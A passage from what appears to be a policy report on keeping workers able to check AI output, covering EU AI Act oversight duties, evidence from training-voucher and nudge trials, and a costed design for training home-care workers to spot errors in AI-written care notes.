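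Replacing the people who can check AI output could become harder. *Verification-Conditioned Use* reports that AI was taking over the tasks juniors used to start on, and that employers were placing more value on evaluating code than on writing it. Many of today's checkers presumably learned to evaluate code by writing a lot of it. No study cited here follows an organisation after its checkers leave, so the size of this risk is unknown.

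He and colleagues recommend that companies plan review capacity as carefully as they plan output, by setting targets for how much work people review and how thoroughly, and by deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. An organisation that did this could probably manage with a small group of checkers, but that group would be a weak safeguard if output doubled and nobody adjusted its workload.

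### What EU law requires of overseers

The EU AI Act will require employers to assign competent people to oversee the AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems used to hire or manage workers, but not one that drafts a report on supplier prices. Articles 14 and 26 concern the particular people assigned to this oversight, while Article 4 concerns the AI literacy of staff in general.

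The European Commission's *Article 14* is mainly about design. It requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it lists what overseers must be able to do. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. The table compares these rules with the four things needed to correct an error.

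| To correct an error, a person needs | Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|
| Suspicion | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias |
| A way to verify | Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, and must have competence and training |
| Time | Not mentioned by name, though "necessary support" could include it |
| Authority | Overseers must be able to override the output or stop the system, and must have the authority to oversee it |

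The rules cover authority best. They are weaker on suspicion, because the trials of general warnings suggest that knowing AI makes mistakes does little by itself to help people catch them. They are weakest on time, because neither article limits how many decisions one person can oversee, and Article 26 leaves employers free to organise their own resources. A company could assign one well-trained person to thousands of decisions, and to object, a regulator would have to argue that this person lacked the necessary support.

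The law therefore allows oversight skill to be concentrated, with one exception. When certain systems identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

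None of these duties applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the obligations for systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses such as hiring, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I, Article 26 applies from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. Employers have 16 more months to train their overseers for Annex III systems, during which workers will not have the protection of these duties.

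### Contesting an AI decision

The people an AI system makes decisions about can sometimes catch errors that specialists would miss. Suppose a warehouse uses an AI system to rate staff, and a worker gets a low score because her scanner was broken for a week. An overseer in the personnel department may know exactly how the system works but not know about the scanner. The worker could explain the problem, but she may not know that the system used the scanner's data, or that an AI system was involved at all.

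The AI Act deals with the second problem. Under Article 26, employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. People must also be told when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them.

Article 86 adds a right to an explanation when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on people and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt, according to *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator RTR.

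The right probably has little practical force before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules for classifying them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*.

Article 86 also doesn't oblige the employer to change the score after explaining it, or even to have someone look at it again. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right to obtain human intervention and contest certain fully automated decisions, but an employer can often point to a manager who made the final decision. Researchers at AlgoSoc argue that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR's own right to an explanation and covers only high-risk systems.

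Oversight skill would help the warehouse worker here. Someone who knows that such systems depend on the data they receive is more likely to ask which scanner readings went into the score. If only specialists and managers know this, the people with the most reason to question a decision are the least equipped to do so. This is an argument rather than a finding, since no cited study compares how often trained and untrained workers contest AI decisions or how often they succeed.

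This can improve without every worker becoming an expert checker. A well-trained union representative could handle challenges for hundreds of colleagues, which would also concentrate skill, but on the workers' side. Article 2(11) of the amended AI Act, set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows national laws and collective agreements to protect workers better than the Act does. A union could use this provision to negotiate what Article 86 leaves out, such as a review of the score by someone with the authority to change it.

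## Which programmes reach the least prepared workers?

There is no good evidence yet that any programme teaches the least prepared workers to catch AI errors. To do that, a programme would have to get them to sign up, get them to finish, and make them better at checking AI output. Vouchers bring some less educated people into training, but randomised trials have mostly measured sign-up, and most of them studied training in general. A few AI courses with tutors report very good results. However, the recent AI programmes report completion or jobs, and none has published a comparison that would show how much of the result it caused.

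### Paying for courses

In January 2006, the Swiss Federal Statistical Office posted vouchers for adult education to 2,437 randomly chosen people aged 20 to 60. The vouchers were worth 200, 750 or 1,500 Swiss francs (a franc was then worth roughly a US dollar), and people could spend them on any course that started by July. *Effects of Adult Education Vouchers on the Labor Market* (Schwerdt, Messer and colleagues, 2011) compared recipients with thousands of people who got no voucher. Neither group knew it was in an experiment.

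Only 18.4% of recipients used their voucher, but the vouchers raised the share of people who took a course at their own expense by about 12 percentage points, from a base of 18%. This effect varied with education. The courses lasted 42 hours on average, and most were related to work, languages or computing.

| Highest education | Share of the population | Rise in self-financed courses | Share of the people who trained because of the voucher |
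|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory school only | 14% | 7 points | 7% |
| Vocational training | 47% | 12 points | 42% |
| University entrance diploma | 8% | 15 points | 10% |
| Higher vocational qualification | 17% | 18 points | 23% |
| University degree | 14% | 15 points | 16% |

The voucher therefore did bring in people with the least education, but at about half the rate of graduates. Since less educated people train less to begin with, seven points may be a large proportional rise for them, but the vouchers still widened the gap with graduates in percentage points. The figures come only from people who were still answering the survey in 2007, and they were slightly keener on adult education than the rest.

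Schwerdt and colleagues conclude that less educated people gain most from adult education, although they are the least likely to use a voucher. The evidence for the gain is weaker than the evidence on who used the vouchers. People with only compulsory schooling who took a course earned 6.9% more a year later than similar people who didn't, while graduates showed no such gain. However, this comparison wasn't randomised. In the randomised comparison, the least educated voucher recipients earned no more than their counterparts without one. No education group had a statistically significant gain, though a 1.5% rise among people with vocational training came close. Across all recipients, the vouchers had no detectable effect on pay or employment.

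The value of the voucher mattered little. The 200-franc voucher raised self-financed training by 10 points and the 1,500-franc one by 14, a difference that could be due to chance. What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on local economic policy, calculates that the smaller voucher was five times as cost-effective. But its *How to evaluate employment training* concludes from the same trial that low-skilled people may need large incentives because they face real barriers. Both readings could be right if small sums mostly move people who were already close to signing up. Schwerdt and colleagues don't break down the effect of each voucher value by education, so the trial can't show whether this is the case.

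It is also unclear whether the vouchers replaced training that employers would have funded. Schwerdt and colleagues found no significant fall in the share of people who took at least one employer-funded course. But according to *Adult education*, which summarises the version of their study published in 2012, the vouchers appeared to crowd out such training.

A Dutch trial gave larger vouchers, and only to low-skilled workers. *The impact of training vouchers on low-skilled workers* (Hidalgo, Oosterbeek and Webbink, 2014) reports that a €1,000 voucher raised participation in training by almost 20 percentage points over two years, from a base of 45%. This is the best evidence that money can change whether low-skilled workers train. The vouchers were expensive, though, because almost 60% of the spending went on training that would have happened anyway. If every voucher cost the full €1,000,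 each additional person trained would have cost about €2,500 (€1,000 ÷ 0.4). What Works Growth puts the figure for another programme, which included career counselling, at £5,000 to £6,000.

Hidalgo and colleagues found that the vouchers had no significant effect on monthly wages or on how often people changed jobs. The vouchers did shift workers towards more general training, which is encouraging for AI literacy because it is a general skill that workers can take from one job to the next.

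Both trials measured sign-up, pay and jobs, but neither tested what people had learned. Swiss participants could redeem their vouchers with an invoice from the course organiser, whether or not they finished the course. Both trials removed a fee, but OpenAI's courses are already free. Subsidising a free AI course would mean paying for the hours it takes, which neither trial did.

### Letters and reminders

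If people don't know that help exists, sending a letter is much cheaper than offering a voucher. *Informing Employees in Small and Medium Sized Firms About Training* (van den Berg, Dauth and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that posted a brochure to about 10,000 randomly chosen German workers in June 2014, while a similar number got no brochure. The brochure explained why training matters and described WeGebAU, a public programme that paid up to half of the course costs for workers under 45 in smaller firms and up to three quarters for older ones.

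| | Under 45, no brochure | Under 45, brochure | 45 and over, no brochure | 45 and over, brochure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew about the subsidy | 21% | 59% | 27% | 65% |
| Used the subsidy | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Took any training | 43% | 50% | 49% | 49% |

The brochure more than doubled awareness of the subsidy but had no detectable effect on its use. Getting the money required the employer's agreement, a course of at least four weeks with a certified provider, and a caseworker's approval. Younger workers did take more training of other kinds, and the increase was largest among those aged 40 to 44, whose rate rose from 39% to 60%. Among older workers who hadn't trained, 36% of those who got the brochure cited the time it would take, compared with 17% of those who didn't get it. The brochure may have made them more aware of the drawbacks of training as well as its benefits.

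The trial can't show how the least educated would respond, because van den Berg and colleagues excluded workers without a vocational qualification, who were eligible for more generous support. They describe a trial by Görlitz and Tamm (2017) of a voucher for low-skilled workers on low incomes. Interviewers told half of about 5,000 people in a telephone survey that the voucher would pay half the cost of a course, up to €500. A year later, those who had been told were more likely to know about the voucher, but no more likely to have used it or to have trained.

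Information about AI itself has had similarly little effect on behaviour. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations and gave some of them experts' assessments of how useful ChatGPT was. This changed what workers believed and what they said they would do, but had only a limited effect on whether they used ChatGPT. An email explaining the value of an AI course could easily change workers' views of the course without getting many more of them to enrol.

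Other light interventions aim to help people finish. Yeomans and Reich asked online learners to write down their study plans before a course started, and completion rose by 29%. Prompts like this cost almost nothing to add, which made them attractive for free courses. Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education*, tested planning prompts and other established techniques with a quarter of a million students in 247 courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford. They expected medium to large effects but found small ones that varied by student and course. They warn that using such techniques across many courses can cut the average benefit to a tenth of what earlier trials suggested.

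Suppose 10% of people finish a course. A 29% increase would raise that to 12.9%, and a tenth of that increase would raise it to 10.3%. The smaller increase would mean 3,000 extra finishers in a course with a million learners, which is a good result for adding one question, but less than one extra finisher in a warehouse with 100 staff. Kizilcec and colleagues conclude that a diverse student body needs more than a small intervention.

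### Encouragement from employers

Danish workers are much more likely to use AI when their employer encourages it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. About 43% had an employer that actively encouraged the use of AI chatbots, and 30% had taken a course on them, usually one their employer organised.

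| | No encouragement | Encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Had used AI chatbots for work | 47% | 83% |
| Used them daily | 8% | 21% |
| Gap between men and women in use | 11.9 points | 5 points |

Training seemed especially effective at narrowing the gaps between groups. Workers with encouraging employers also reported 10% to 40% larger benefits, such as time saved and better quality.

Employers decided for themselves whom to encourage, so this was not an experiment. A firm may promote AI because its staff already use it, or because its work suits AI unusually well. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers in the same occupation and got similar results when they adjusted for differences between firms and between workers' tasks. The results also held when they used colleagues' answers to establish whether an employer encouraged AI, so enthusiasts who overstate their employer's support can't explain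 them. Something the survey didn't measure, such as an unusually capable manager, could still explain some of the effect, but the bias would have to be large to account for the whole 36-point difference.

More seriously, the survey covers only workers in occupations exposed to AI chatbots, such as accountants, software developers, teachers and office clerks. It includes no cleaners, care workers or warehouse staff, and comparing men and women in the same office job is a poor substitute for comparing people with strong and weak literacy. The survey also measured AI use rather than skill at checking its output. If encouragement makes people use AI more without making them better at checking it, more errors will get through.

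Relying on employers would also leave many workers out. In Britain, 26% of small organisations don't use AI, compared with 3% of large ones (Grant, 2026, *Building an AI-ready workforce*). An employer that doesn't use AI has little reason to teach it, even though its staff may encounter it in their next job.

### Courses with tutors

Nearly one in three adults in OECD countries has low literacy or numeracy. Offering and advertising courses "consistently fails this group", according to the OECD's *Navigating Life with Low Literacy and Numeracy* (2026). Most of them can understand basic sentences, but reading takes them effort. In England and the United States, more of them have weak numeracy than weak literacy, which affects their chances of noticing that a percentage or a dose looks wrong.

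The OECD recommends reaching these adults through people they already trust, such as employers, trade unions, community groups and health services. It favours free teaching built around the tasks of the job, with at least partial protection against lost pay. It also finds that intensive teaching in context works better for them than short, abstract lessons. These conclusions come from a policy review, not a trial of AI training, but they are evidence against relying on one-hour online courses for this group.

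FinEstAI, a Finnish-Estonian course for women over 50, comes closer to what the OECD recommends. It lasted more than two months and combined online lectures and exercises with a hackathon in Tallinn and a workshop in Helsinki. Central Baltic's *FinEstAI Training Programme Achieves Exceptionally High Completion Rate* reports that almost everyone who enrolled finished, and nearly a hundred women came to the closing event. In the German version of SAP's introduction to AI, only about a quarter of those who enrolled earned the full certificate.

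The course evidently kept its participants, but it had no comparison group. The project manager described them as highly motivated, and women who commit to two months of study and a trip abroad would probably have finished many other courses. By most measures they were not among the least prepared, since the course was for people in office roles such as communications and human resources. Older workers train less than younger ones, so filling a course with women over 50 is an achievement. The published results cover only completion, so they don't show whether the women can now catch errors in AI output.

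FutureDotNow, a British digital skills charity, worked with people much further from office jobs. In south-west England, its partners taught essential digital and AI skills to participants in the Restart Scheme, a government programme for unemployed people. Participants had workshops with a tutor, one-to-one coaching and supported practice, and could earn digital badges. According to FutureDotNow's *How to be work-ready in the age of AI*, this "almost doubles jobseekers' chances of getting a job".

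That would be an extraordinary effect. To believe it, readers would need to know who the participants were compared with and how they came to be on the course, and FutureDotNow's summary explains neither. If the course mostly took healthier and more confident jobseekers, they might have found work at twice the rate of the others even if it had taught them nothing. The real effect could still be large. Of the programmes with results, this one comes closest to reaching the least prepared, measured by digital experience, and a trial that assigned places at random would be well worth its cost. However, FutureDotNow measured confidence and employment, not the ability to catch AI errors.

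Barnsley, a town in northern England, is about to try several designs at once. In November 2026 the government awarded more than £800,000 to four local projects, described in the Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders to gain practical AI* (2026):

- Barnsley College will take mobile training units to hospital and social care staff for short taster sessions.
- Atheni, a training company, will work with 140 people, most of them 40 or older, in six manufacturing, engineering and construction firms. They will use AI on their own firm's quotes, tenders and safety paperwork.
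- Fossu and its partners will run practical projects for 100 residents, including young people and women returning to work.
- Optimise Cyber Solutions and a partner will help 20 small businesses adopt AI.

These projects go to the workplace or start from a local problem, instead of waiting for people to find a website. The safety paperwork is especially promising for teaching people to check AI output, because a builder may know from experience that a procedure is wrong. But the projects have no results yet, and the announcement mentions no comparison groups. Participating firms will presumably be willing ones, so good results might not carry over to other firms. If the four projects shared £800,000 equally, Atheni's would cost about £1,400 per person and Fossu's £2,000.

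An earlier Barnsley scheme, Getting Job Ready with AI, shows how easily a programme can miss the least prepared. It began in September and takes referrals from Jobcentres. According to the Cabinet Office's *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training to help them find work* (2026), it is for people who are "already comfortable using technology in everyday life" but want more confidence with AI. That is a sensible entry rule for a course on AI, but someone who has never sent an email needs a different course first, and a high completion rate would not show whether that person had been helped.

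### When the employer picks

England's new apprenticeship in AI and automation is far more substantial than an online course, but so far it has mostly gone to people who already had a job. In its first few months, up to April 2026, 500 people started it. In UK Parliament's *Apprentices* (2026), a minister reported that 86% of them, about 430 people, had worked for the same employer for more than a year.

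This helps with oversight, because people who have done a job for years know what a correct invoice or care plan looks like and can use what they learn straight away. The 86% may also include clerks and machine operators who hadn't been trained in a decade. The figure doesn't show occupation or education, so it doesn't prove that employers chose people who were already ahead. It does show that few places went to people trying to get into work, who have no employer to put them forward.

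Employers may favour stronger candidates because they want a return on the time they pay for, and someone who learns quickly is the safest choice. Caseworkers in the German subsidy programme told researchers that firms usually took the initiative, often with particular workers in mind. Officials may favour stronger candidates too. An analysis of German training vouchers for unemployed people, co-written by Fitzenberger, found clearly positive effects for the low-skilled, but the pattern of results suggested that the vouchers tended to go to people with better prospects. If so, officials passed over some of the people who would have gained most.

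An employer can avoid this selection problem by training a whole team or shift, or by drawing lots when there are too few places. Barnsley's AI Career Launchpad instead opens similar training to residents of all ages, with six months of study and paid placements. The programme costs more than £400,000, and how the college will select people matters as much as how an employer does.

### A design for a care provider

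Suppose a care provider has 40 workers who visit people at home. After each visit, the worker describes it aloud into a phone, and an AI system writes the care note for the next worker. In one note, the system writes that a client took 50 mg of a medicine when she took 15 mg. In another, it writes that she ate lunch when she had pushed the plate away. The worker who made the visit can spot these errors, but nobody in the office can.

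The provider enrols everyone and lets people opt out. It schedules four 90-minute sessions in paid hours and hires relief staff to cover the visits. Workers attend in groups of eight with a tutor who knows care work. The tutor reads notes aloud where that helps, because six hours of teaching won't make a struggling reader fluent.

The practice material comes from the provider's own notes, with names removed. Workers watch a short recording of a staged visit, say what they saw, and only then read the AI's note and compare the two. Some notes contain a wrong number, some leave out something important such as a fall, and some are correct. The correct ones are essential, since workers who learn only that AI makes mistakes may start rejecting good notes.

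Each worker checks 20 notes against recordings before the course, right after it and three months later. Eight of the notes contain an error. The provider records how many errors each worker catches and how many sound notes they reject, because a worker who flags all 20 will catch every error but also reject 12 sound notes. If the provider draws lots to decide which teams take the course first, it can compare them with the teams still waiting, although with only 40 workers the comparison would detect only a large effect.

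Finally, every worker knows which senior colleague to phone about a doubtful note. That colleague is named on the rota and has two hours a week for the task and the authority to correct the record. Workers don't have to write anything to make a report.

| Part of the design | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Enrolling everyone in paid hours | The call centre trial of mentoring supports enrolling people who didn't ask; no trial here isolates the effect of paid time |
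| A tutor and small groups | The same trial, by analogy; FinEstAI and FutureDotNow, without a usable comparison |
| Practice on errors from the job | The French school workshop, which wasn't randomised and used other material |
| Recalling the visit before reading the note | Mixed results from the study of skin diagnosis |
| A test of error-catching | None needed to justify it as a measure; whether it also teaches is unknown |
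| A named person with authority | Argument only |

Nobody has tested the whole package. Each part is reasonable to try, but they could all fail together, for example if workers do well on recordings and then sign off real notes unread at the end of a long shift. A prompt in the software, like the traffic light that helped the Pakistani doctors, could also help by comparing each recorded dose with the prescription, though it couldn't check the lunch.

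The costs below are invented but not unrealistic.

| Item | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|
| Relief staff for 240 hours of training and 40 hours of tests, at £16 an hour | £4,480 |
| Tutor, 45 hours at £50 | £2,250 |
| Preparing notes and recordings, 20 hours at £20 | £400 |
| Named person, 100 hours at £20 | £2,000 |
| Total | £9,130 |
| Per worker | £228 |

This is far less than the roughly €3,800 that the German programme spent on each participant, because the course is much shorter, but far more than the cost of a free online course. Suppose the provider emails everyone a link to a free course and pays for the hour. If 13% finish, the share of HMRC staff who completed their first module, about five people will have taken the course at a total cost of £80. If one of them learns to catch errors, the provider has paid £80 for one competent checker. If 36 workers finish the taught course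 and half of them learn to catch errors, the provider has paid about £507 for each of the 18 competent checkers.

The online course is therefore cheaper per checker in this example, and an employer who needed only one checker should choose it. But each of the 40 workers is the only person who can check their own notes, and sending the link again won't produce the other 17 checkers. Whether 17 more checkers are worth another £9,050, or about £530 each, depends on how often the notes are wrong and what happens when they are. If only four people learned from the taught course, it would cost about £2,280 per checker, so the provider should pay for the test before repeating the course.

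Checking the notes would cost more than either course. If the provider makes 150 visits a day and each note takes two minutes to check, checking would take five hours a day and cost about £29,000 a year at £16 an hour. The provider could cover this from the time its staff save on writing notes, as long as it hasn't already filled that time with extra visits.
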